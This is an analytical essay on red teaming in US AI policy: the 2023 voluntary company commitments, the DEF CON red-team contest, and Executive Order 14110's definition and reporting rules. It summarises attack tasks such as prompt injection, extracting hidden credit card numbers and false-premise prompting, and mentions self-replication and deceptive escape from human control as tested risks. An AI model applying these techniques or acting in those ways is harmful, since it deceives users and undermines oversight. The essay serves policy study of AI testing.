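# Red teaming in Biden White House AI policy: the 2023 voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

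## Red teaming and the July 2023 company commitments

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. In 2023 the White House under President Joe Biden made it central to its policy on artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their new models, and on 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave "AI red-teaming" an official definition. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The commitments and the order both used the term for quite different kinds of work, from checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon to checking whether its answers discriminate.

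The term "red teaming" comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as a real intruder might. In cybersecurity, red teams came to examine an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, distinguish this from penetration testing, which measures the weak points of a particular target.

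AI developers had broadened the term further before the White House adopted it. An early proposal for AI red teams, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was mainly about security: cyberattacks that use AI, and attacks that fool AI systems with specially crafted inputs. Microsoft founded an AI red team the same year, and Singh and colleagues recount that it expanded its work from security holes to offensive and false content. In 2022 OpenAI had experts search its image generator DALL·E 2 for bias and harassment, and Anthropic had crowdworkers attack its language model and let them decide what counted as a harmful answer. The White House adopted a broad meaning that the companies already used and that many security specialists disliked.

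### What an AI red team looks for

The oldest target of red teaming is system security, meaning whether attackers can break into an AI system, manipulate it or steal from it. For example, a tester might try to get a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's card number. It is usually easy to tell whether such an attack worked.

Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do that would help cause large-scale harm, such as aiding weapons design or cyberattacks. They can be a problem even when the model works exactly as its makers intended. Testers try to find out how much the model's answers would help someone with bad intentions, which takes a specialist in the weapon or attack to judge.

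Societal harm is harm to people or groups from a system's outputs, often in ordinary use. For example, a model might write warmer job references for men than for women. This disadvantages women even though nobody has attacked the system, and no single reference proves the pattern. Such harm fits awkwardly with red teaming, which consists of playing the adversary. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." Another, who worked in cybersecurity, said colleagues in that field get annoyed when people count fairness and transparency work as red teaming, and say "that's not really red-teaming".

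That objection is partly about who gets to define the term, but it also reflects a practical worry. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, because the older field already has tools, methods and trained people, and AI systems also contain ordinary software that needs testing. Majumdar and colleagues also want AI testers to learn from cybersecurity, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about scope. They argue that red teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions, so a good team should include ethicists, policy experts and people who know the setting where the system will run. Both sides can point to real precedents. The history doesn't settle whether a test for bias counts as red teaming, and it seems more useful to ask whether such a test finds what it is meant to find.

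The "bio" and "cyber" risks in the White House texts are mostly dangerous capabilities rather than threats to the model's own security. The cyber item in the July commitments concerns whether a model can help its user find and exploit holes in other people's software. The companies addressed break-ins to the model itself mainly in separate promises to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The promise about outsiders refers to vulnerabilities that remain "even after robust red-teaming", so the drafters evidently expected red teaming to catch some of those too. The policy therefore used one name for three kinds of test: for dangerous capabilities, for security flaws in the model, and for offensive output. Passing one doesn't mean passing the others, since a model with well-guarded weights might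 still write malware on request, and one too weak to help an attacker might still insult its users.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

On 4 May 2023, the White House announced a large public exercise to be held that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation*, 2023). Its stated purpose was to explore how well models aligned with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The White House had published the Blueprint, a set of five non-binding principles, the previous autumn. The Framework came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards.

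The idea had come from hackers at AI Village, the group that runs DEF CON's AI events. Sven Cattell, the group's founder, writes in its *Generative Red Team Recap* that he and his colleagues began planning in 2022 and wanted a mix of security and safety challenges. By his account, they gave up in January 2023 because, after the release of ChatGPT, the AI companies saw them as more critics looking for embarrassing output. A successful trial with college students that March, and then support from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, brought the companies back. The companies' conditions included hiding from players which model was which.

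Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release, describes how the event worked. Eight developers supplied language models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges awarded points. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models.

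The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21 tasks and match each to principles from the Blueprint. Four tasks were clearly about security and three about bias. The security tasks were extracting a hidden credit card number, persuading the model to grant administrator rights on a fictional company's network, and two kinds of prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the model's instructions. In the bias tasks, players had to get the model to call one group of people less valuable than another, state a falsehood based on a demographic stereotype, or treat a minority group and a majority group inconsistently ("overcorrection"). Most of the other tasks concerned false or contradictory statements. By the slides' counts, the security tasks accounted for 29% of all conversations and the bias tasks for just under 10%.

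The contest barely tested for dangerous capabilities. No task involved getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and the closest was to get instructions for secretly watching someone. An open contest with teenagers in the room would have been a poor place to test such capabilities further. But as a result, the event, which officials later cited in favour of broad red teaming, tried out only two of the three kinds of test.

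The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) reports success rates for some of the tasks, based on the transparency report the organisers released in April 2024. The table shows these rates alongside the number of conversations from the slides.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | over half |
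| Do mathematics wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Grant administrator rights | 1,378 | over half |
| Invent a geographic landmark | 1,069 | 61% |
| Call one group less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| State false law | 435 | 45% |
| Show overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |

The overall success rate is uncertain. The slides list 2,702 accepted submissions out of 6,384 and a rate of 45.39%, but those counts give 42.3%. The printed rate would fit a total of about 5,950, so perhaps some 430 submissions were never graded, though the slides include no explanation. The transparency report's executive summary, which appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), has no overall rate, and The Washington Post gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, not successes. Roughly 42% is the safest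 reading. The discrepancy matters little, since the rate combines failures as different as arithmetic slips and racist statements and doesn't describe any one risk.

The rates also cover only what people chose to submit, so they can't show how often a model goes wrong in normal use. They do suggest that developers had trained their models harder against open bigotry than against error. The most successful strategies, according to the report, looked much like ordinary prompting. Asking a question with a false premise worked well, while the familiar trick of telling the model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. An innocent user who mentions a mistaken belief can therefore steer a model as effectively as an attacker. This is a reason to test for harms in ordinary use, and to doubt that people playing attackers are the best testers for them.

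The tasks also differed in how easily they could be graded. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that one participant at the event got a model to rank doctors above other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this met the challenge about less valuable groups. Some thought the model had only described the profession's use to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, thought the model had failed, because "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly". At a trial run in July, Cattell had been unable to grade several submissions for lack of the right cultural background. The credit card numbers did not present this problem. The AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, which set out plans for the next year's event, warned that "fuzzier definitions around bias and harms" would make reports of flaws slower to review.

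Reporters had no settled definition of red teaming either. In mid-August, NPR (2023) explained it as a cybersecurity practice of attacking software to find its vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) described it as testing technology for "the inaccuracies and biases within it".

Alan Mislove, assistant director for data and democracy at the White House science office, used the event that same month to make the case for a broad scope. Mislove argued that outside red teaming had long helped cybersecurity teams find risks they had not thought of, and that the exercise had shown it could do the same, at scale, for "other key AI risks including bias, discrimination, and privacy". Because different people notice different failures, Mislove argued, testing should be continuous and involve people of varied backgrounds. Mislove also hoped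 that the event would make such outside testing a normal expectation of AI companies and thereby increase their accountability.

Some of this holds up. Community college students and local activists did find failures. CyberScoop describes a participant who knew Oklahoma's history and caught a model praising an early state politician while leaving out his part in passing segregation laws. A conventional security team would probably have missed that. But Mislove was writing while the organisers were still analysing the data. The exercise showed that outsiders can get models to give biased answers on demand, but not how common those answers are or whom they hurt, which one would need to know to call a system discriminatory.

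Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, raised a related objection within days of the event. They argued that red teaming could serve only one of the Blueprint's five principles, the one on safe and effective systems, and could not by itself deliver privacy, explanations, a human alternative or protection from discrimination. The organisers, however, had matched their tasks to four of the five principles, including 11 tasks to algorithmic discrimination. I think the two positions are compatible only if one distinguishes finding a fault from protecting people against it. A contest can turn up a discriminatory sentence, but somebody still has to fix the model, and a person refused a job still needs a law to invoke.

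### What the companies promised

On 21 July, three weeks before DEF CON, Biden presented eight voluntary commitments from leading developers. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a White House document, lists the seven companies that signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published the full text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*.

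In the first promise, on red teaming, the companies commit to testing by their own staff and by outsiders in areas that include "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". For every major public release within the text's scope, they also promise to develop a detailed testing regime that draws on independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to five risks: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks.

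The same verb covers all five items, so on paper a company must give bias as much attention as bioweapons, but the guidance is much more detailed for some items than for others. For biological, chemical and radiological risks, testers are to look at how a system could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". For cyber risks, they are to look at how it could help someone discover and exploit vulnerabilities, with a caution that the same skills have defensive uses and may belong in a product. The last item reads, in full, "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination."

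The item on "bias and discrimination" is harder to test than the one on self-replication, which is nearly as short but describes something a tester can try to make happen. "Bias and discrimination" covers a slur, a skewed set of pictures of chief executives and a pattern of rejected loan applications, and each would need a different test. The item doesn't specify which groups to compare, in what kind of use, or how large a difference would count as a failure. The DEF CON organisers had to supply such details themselves, and their judges still disagreed about the doctors. A company could meet the promise with a serious study of hiring advice or with an afternoon of rude prompts. The drafters also left discrimination out of their stated reasons for red teaming, which were successful products, public confidence and national security threats.

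Bias comes up again later in the text, more often than biological risk does. In the sixth promise, the companies undertake to publish reports on significant new models. These are to include the company's safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, and a "discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias". A discussion is a less strict requirement than test results, but the companies may withhold information about dangerous capabilities if publishing it would be irresponsible, and there is no such exception for bias. The seventh promise is to prioritise research on societal risks, including how to avoid harmful bias, while no comparable promise singles out research on biological risk.

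The White House's introduction sorts these duties under three headings. Testing comes under "Safety", which lists societal risks alongside biological and cybersecurity ones. "Trust" covers "ensuring that the technology does not promote bias and discrimination", labels for AI-generated content, and the protection of children. Taken literally, the duty to prevent bias is stronger than the duty to test for it, because it concerns how the technology behaves and not only what someone has checked. But none of the eight promises puts that duty into effect. The companies promised to look for bias, discuss it and research it, but not to keep it below any level or withhold a model that shows it. They set no such limit for dangerous capabilities either.

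Under the scope clause, promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. The promise of red teaming therefore left out every model already on the market. This limit is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, which tend to grow with a model's power, making the next model the main concern. It makes little sense for societal harm, because a model that screens job applicants can discriminate without being the most powerful in the world, and a cheap older model may well reach more people.

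Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Several had no prospect of overtaking GPT-4 and might never have had a model to test under the July wording. The text for this second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore compares each new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This brought in smaller developers, but a company could still release any number of models weaker than its own best one without red teaming them.

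The September text also adds a qualifier, asking companies to give attention to the five risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A maker of image software can sensibly skip the test for radiological weapons. But the company itself decides what is relevant, and it can most easily dismiss societal risk because that is the vaguest of the five.

Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on public evidence and points out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether they kept their promises. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the wording often left unclear what would count as success. The closest thing to a check was the companies' promise to describe their red teaming procedures in their published reports. The White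 House had called the July 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that further executive action would follow.

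## How Executive Order 14110 defined red teaming and what it required

The Biden Administration issued the promised executive action, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order covered subjects ranging from visas to hospital software, and red teaming appeared in only four places: a definition, an instruction to NIST to write guidelines, a duty on some companies to report test results, and a request for advice to federal agencies. The definition was broad enough to include bias, but the reporting duty, the only one of these provisions aimed at companies, initially left it out.

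### The definition

Section 3(d) defines red teaming broadly, as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI systems. In security, vulnerabilities are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. "Flaws" is a much broader term that would also cover a chatbot's arithmetic errors. The order also defines AI systems broadly, to include any software, hardware or tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI". A bank's loan-scoring program would qualify, so the definition of red teaming reached well beyond the frontier models covered by the July commitments.

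Under section 3(d), most of the familiar features of red teaming are usual but not required. The testing happens "often in a controlled environment" and is "most often" done by dedicated teams "that adopt adversarial methods". A structured test for flaws therefore counts even if nobody plays the attacker. For example, a company could feed a model several thousand ordinary job applications and compare the results for men and women. That would fit the definition, although a security specialist would probably call it an audit.

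The definition's first example of a flaw or vulnerability is "harmful or discriminatory outputs from an AI system". The "or" means that a discriminatory output counts without separate proof of harm. The other examples are "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, and risks from misuse. The definition does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, although both fit under harmful outputs or misuse.

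The sequence of examples in section 3(d) carries no legal weight, so listing "harmful or discriminatory outputs" first doesn't make societal harm the priority. "Outputs" also covers only what the system itself produces. The order's instructions on housing refer instead to "discriminatory outcomes", such as a landlord turning away a tenant because of a screening report. Testing the software alone can't show whether a skewed report will lead to a refusal, because that depends on what the landlord does with it.

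### What companies and agencies had to do

The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to produce guidelines to help developers carry out red teaming, "especially of dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed, or could easily be modified to pose, a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples of serious risk, which did not include discrimination, were help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

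Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies developing these models report to the government. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of model weights, and the results of red teaming, including what the company had done about any problems.

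Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second would need about 12 days at full theoretical speed to reach that total. The order also required owners to report data centres with at least that capacity. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently accepted that a smaller model could be dangerous in a sensitive field, but they lowered the threshold only for biology. A small model that screened job applicants would have fallen below the threshold, and the July commitments would not have covered it either.

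Commerce had only 90 days to impose the reporting duty, so for about six months companies would have to report without NIST's guidelines. The order filled this period with a temporary list. Companies had to include the results of any red teaming they had done on four subjects:

- how far the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them;
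- the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events";
- the possibility of self-replication.

These correspond to the first four of the five risks in the July commitments, in the same order. The fifth, societal risks such as bias and discrimination, is missing. The phrase "real or virtual events" more naturally refers to the July item about connecting models to tools and other systems, though one could stretch it to cover a hiring decision.

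The order doesn't explain why it left out bias tests. The reason may be that a law about national defence is an awkward basis for demanding their results, or that the whole section dealt with models the order defined by their security risks. Bias tests could still have been added later, because companies were to report on "relevant AI red-team testing" based on NIST's guidance once it was issued, and nothing in the section prevented NIST from including bias in that guidance.

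The section also required companies to report test results but did not expressly order them to run tests. The temporary list applied to "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to send. Commerce might have questioned an empty report, but companies that tested more still had more to disclose.

A hypothetical example shows how the definition and the duty differed. A company finishes a model above the threshold in March 2024, and its testers make three discoveries.

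| Finding | Within the definition? | Reportable before NIST guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| The model guides a novice through growing a dangerous virus | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes a working exploit for a flaw in hospital software | Yes | Yes |
| The model ranks identical résumés lower under typically Black names | Yes | No |

Bias was not the temporary list's only omission. The list mentioned biological weapons but not chemical ones, so it would not have covered a finding about nerve gas. NIST had an obvious reason to add chemical weapons later, because they appeared in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but it had no such prompt to add bias.

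Section 10.1(b)(viii) told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, to make recommendations to agencies on a list of topics. One item was external testing, "including AI red-teaming for generative AI". The next was "testing and safeguards against discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". Under section 3(d), red teaming already included looking for discriminatory outputs, so the second item partly repeats the first. Perhaps the drafters also wanted agencies to test for bias by other methods.

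The order had stronger provisions on discrimination elsewhere. It directed OMB to set required minimum practices for agencies using AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, assessing and reducing "disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination". Section 7, on civil rights, encouraged two financial regulators to require the companies they oversee to check their lending models for bias, but it did not mention red teaming. The order thus assigned most of its bias testing to organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, and most of its red teaming to the developers of the largest models. This division is defensible, but it meant that the reference to discrimination in section 3(d) had little effect on what developers had to report.

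### Objections from security specialists

Security specialists objected more to the breadth of the definition than to testing for bias. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the order had turned red teaming into an umbrella term that "arguably encompasses" penetration testing, automated scanning and rewards for outsiders who report bugs. They warned against conflating these because each uses a different method. A company could run an automated scan, call it red teaming, and appear to have done what a team of specialists would have done over several months.

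Yet Chopra and Geiger, who had been a judge at the DEF CON exercise, welcomed the inclusion of discriminatory outputs. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research, similarly told NIST that testing was a key safeguard against "poor security, discrimination, bias, inaccuracy" and other bad outputs, but insisted that it was only one part of a proper programme.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* makes the fullest argument for tying the term to security, and treats the imitation of real adversaries as the defining feature of red teaming. Section 3(d) made that feature optional. The paper also cites a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams, which found that the two groups did different work under the same name. None of the cyber teams attacked an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning a system for weak points first. The paper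 still doesn't argue for testing security alone, since it counts harms to people and society among the new risks of AI and advises red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when a test covers psychological and social harms. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that some security workers take a harder line and dismiss fairness testing.

Another criticism came from David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who also runs a security-testing company. He told Axios in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* that testers should shift their attention from a model's outputs to its algorithms and data. This could help explain why a model is biased, but it is a poor substitute for checking outputs, because liability under US discrimination law often depends on results. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an employer may have to stop using a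 neutral-looking hiring tool that selects one group less often, unless the tool serves a business need that a less discriminatory tool would not meet.

Some researchers have the opposite worry, that a focus on security draws attention away from bias. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of prompts for red teaming for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They argue that the field inherited a view of harm as something caused by hostile people, and that this view sidelines harms such as stereotyping. They cite, for example, a finding that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. Their argument makes it easier to defend section 3(d) for making adversarial methods optional, since a definition that required an attacker would have excluded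 many of the tests most likely to find discrimination.

### Was the definition too vague to regulate by?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues called the order's description of red teaming "strikingly vague". It left open which risks red teaming can catch, who should take part, and what should happen to the findings. They suspected that the term was better suited to rallying people than to making rules, and warned that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", a show of safety with little substance. Testers found problems in all six of the company and public exercises they examined, but no developer withheld a model because of the findings.

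Their survey of 104 research papers found just as little agreement. Sixty-nine studied risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 studied risks that people agree on, such as leaks of private information, while 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues thought the disputed risks were getting too much attention. They classed instructions for building a bomb as a disputed risk, on the grounds that such information is already public and may be acceptable in some contexts, so the split doesn't separate societal harms from security risks, or minor risks from serious ones.

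A short definition could hardly have answered all these questions, and the order told NIST to fill in the details. Companies were also ready to use the definition as it stood. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes it in full and adds that NIST's guidelines would draw partly on the practices of developers like OpenAI. Using those practices would make the guidelines workable, but it would also give companies influence over the standard for judging companies.

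More recently, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, then used a simulation to test how the wording of instructions affects results. They rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions that named different harms at three levels of detail. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than those in between.

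The researchers conclude that choosing which risks to cover is part of designing an exercise, because the instructions limit what testers can find. If so, the order's temporary list could have shaped testing as well as reporting, since a company that must report on four subjects has a reason to tell its testers to look for those four. The result about definitions counts against the critics' argument that the order should have defined harms precisely. But the simulation covered physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy, not discrimination, and testing against a clear target may be more useful than testing against a vague one, even if it produces fewer successes.

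Section 3(d) mentions only dedicated teams and developers as participants in red teaming. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues for recruiting members of the groups that a stereotype targets, because they know it best and suffer most from it. It also cites evidence that the work is taxing and can leave participants feeling that the AI is evaluating them.

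### Can a red team find discrimination?

Friedler, Singh and colleagues argue in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that red teaming works when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, such as a leaked credit card number, but works badly when the result is "complex or contested", as with fairness, their main example. They recommend combining it with outside audits, public consultation and assessments of a system's likely effects. Brian Chen, a co-author, told Axios that the enthusiasm for red teaming was "side-lining other necessary AI accountability mechanisms".

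This criticism is fairer when applied to what the order asked of private developers, who faced a reporting duty built around red teaming but no comparable duty to assess discrimination. It goes too far when applied to the whole order, because the required practices for federal agencies included public consultation, checks for discrimination and a human remedy for people harmed by a decision.

Red teams may also miss bias because it can be visible only in statistics across many outputs. Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés with typically white names and 1,000 equally good ones with typically Black names. It recommends interviews for 52% of the first group and 47% of the second. Each rejection might look reasonable by itself, so a tester who read them one at a time could miss the pattern. If the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about one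 time in 40. With 100 résumés in each group, chance would produce such a gap about half the time. By contrast, one working exploit is enough to show a security flaw, however many attempts it took.

Even a well-measured gap doesn't settle whether the model has failed, and the order set no threshold for deciding. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of discrimination. Here the lower rate is about 90% of the higher one, so the model would pass, though 50 fewer people per thousand would get an interview.

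*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of similar size. The researchers generated 250 résumés for a social work job and gave each one four names, typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarised the résumés, and another model played a hiring manager who saw only the summaries. The summaries scored almost the same across the groups on a standard measure of quality. But with summaries from one model, Llama-2-7B, the simulated manager chose white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic ones. The bias shrank considerably when the researchers hid the names from Llama-2-7B and restored them for the manager, so most of it came from the summaries.

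The experiment shows that a model can pass a reasonable-looking fairness test and still bias the decisions that people make with it. It doesn't show how much discrimination such tools cause in practice, and a simulated manager may not behave like a real one. The five models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the order's reporting requirement would not have covered any of them.

In another experiment, Zollo and colleagues tested red teaming itself, using seven language models as attackers. Each wrote 1,000 questions designed to draw out offensive remarks, and the researchers used them to compare how four chatbots responded about women. Llama3-8B looked the worst of the four when the results from all seven attackers were combined, but the best when only Mistral-7B's questions were used. A company could therefore get a good result through its choice of attacker, whether or not it meant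 to. If the order had required companies to report red-team results on bias without specifying the method, the reports could have been nearly impossible to compare. The researchers suggest using several attackers together.

Microsoft's red team argues in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that red teams help to find out what needs measuring. Standard benchmarks can only measure harms that someone has already thought of, whereas red teamers explore unfamiliar behaviour and then help to build tests for it. A tester might notice that a model calls one applicant "compassionate" and another "experienced", and a statistician could then check the pattern across thousands of résumés. Despite their criticisms, Feffer and colleagues also found that in all six of their cases red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Reality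 Check* (2025) describes red teaming as especially valuable in employment, education and healthcare, where harms may emerge gradually or fall mainly on marginalised groups.

The statistical objection is therefore strong against traditional red teaming but weaker against red teaming as the order defined it. Measuring interview rates across 2,000 résumés is a structured effort to find flaws, so section 3(d) covers it. The definition was loose enough to include the right test for bias, but that looseness, which worried Geiger and Chopra, also let a company choose a much worse test.

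### Legal protection for people who test for bias

Geiger and Chopra also warned that outsiders who probe a model for bias might be breaking the law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Security researchers acting in good faith are exempt, but it was unclear whether that exemption covered someone trying to make a chatbot produce discriminatory answers. The order didn't address independent research.

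Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for a new exemption covering research into bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported a version covering research into AI trustworthiness in general. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (October 2024), the head of the office recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted all of the office's recommendations on new exemptions that month, according to the Copyright Alliance's *U.S. Copyright Office Activities in 2024*.

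The office refused the exemption, which it considered unnecessary. It found that opening a new account with valid details after a ban doesn't bypass a technical lock, even if it breaks the company's terms of service, and that a cleverly worded prompt doesn't bypass one either. It also found that neither limits on how fast a user can send questions nor the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful answers control access to a copyrighted work. The office feared that an exemption would imply that similar research without one was illegal. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed on most points but thought that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions could violate section 1201.

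This is reassuring to people who test for bias by asking questions, but it is an agency's reading of one law, not a court ruling, and the office said it wasn't approving the conduct. It also concluded that the main obstacle to such research was the companies' control of their own platforms, which no copyright exemption could remove. In one case it considered, the image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned a researcher who was studying whether its system copied protected images, and who finished the project by opening more accounts. Bans and usage limits are likely to obstruct bias research more than searching for a single exploit, because measuring a five-point gap takes thousands of queries.

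## What companies and agencies tested before January 2025

Nobody monitored whether companies kept the July commitments, so most evidence of what they tested comes from what they chose to publish. Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using only the companies' own documents up to 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies whose main models produced no images or audio automatically got full marks for the promise to label such content, which raised the average. Without that promise, it would be about 47%.

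### What companies disclosed about red teaming

The companies averaged only 35% on red teaming. Seven earned the point for testing by their own staff, and eight for testing by outsiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering all five risks in the commitments.

| Company | Own staff | Outsiders | Gap in coverage of the five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | None |
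| Google | Yes | Yes | Tool use and interaction with other systems |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Self-replication, tool use |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Weapons and cyber capabilities, among others |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Self-replication, tool use |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Self-replication and autonomy |
| IBM, Inflection | No | No | Coverage incomplete, no missing risk singled out |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No relevant evidence found |
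| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | No relevant evidence found |

The researchers did not name bias as the missing risk for any company. Amazon described red teaming for fairness and Google for societal risks, and both lost the point because they had not shown tests for other risks on the list. But this is weak evidence that companies tested well for bias, because the researchers scored whether red teaming covered each risk, not how thoroughly.

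A company that scored zero may still have done testing. Salesforce reported 19 internal red teaming exercises but got no credit because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe tested its image generator internally but lost the point because it was unclear which risks it had looked for. Apart from the sixth promise, on public reports, the companies had not promised to publish such details. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept their promises without showing it.

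Some of the points look too generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for outside testing solely by taking part in the DEF CON exercise, a month before they signed the commitments. Scale AI wasn't one of the eight developers that supplied models for it. Anthropic got the point for full coverage because it described red teaming for national security, weapons, and trust and safety. That description doesn't mention self-replication or tool use, and Amazon and Meta lost the same point for those omissions. Anthropic may have deserved the point, since it had published results on self-replication and discrimination elsewhere, but the stated reason doesn't establish that.

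The scores also show little agreement about which tests count as safety tests. Cohere published results on toxicity and bias but got no credit for reporting safety evaluations, because it had not covered severe risks such as weapons. The researchers also did not count Adobe's work on fairness as safety research. OpenAI earned the point for reporting on societal risks by assessing weapons risks and effects on different occupations, although the promise gave fairness and bias as its examples. Meta reported on weapons, cybersecurity and child safety but not on bias, and did not get that point.

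*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* lists "Bias and Fairness" as an area for outside testers, alongside natural sciences and cybersecurity, and suggests asking whether a model shows bias in decisions about hiring, education and credit. But OpenAI's priorities varied by product. For GPT-4, it put natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own first, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and biased pictures.

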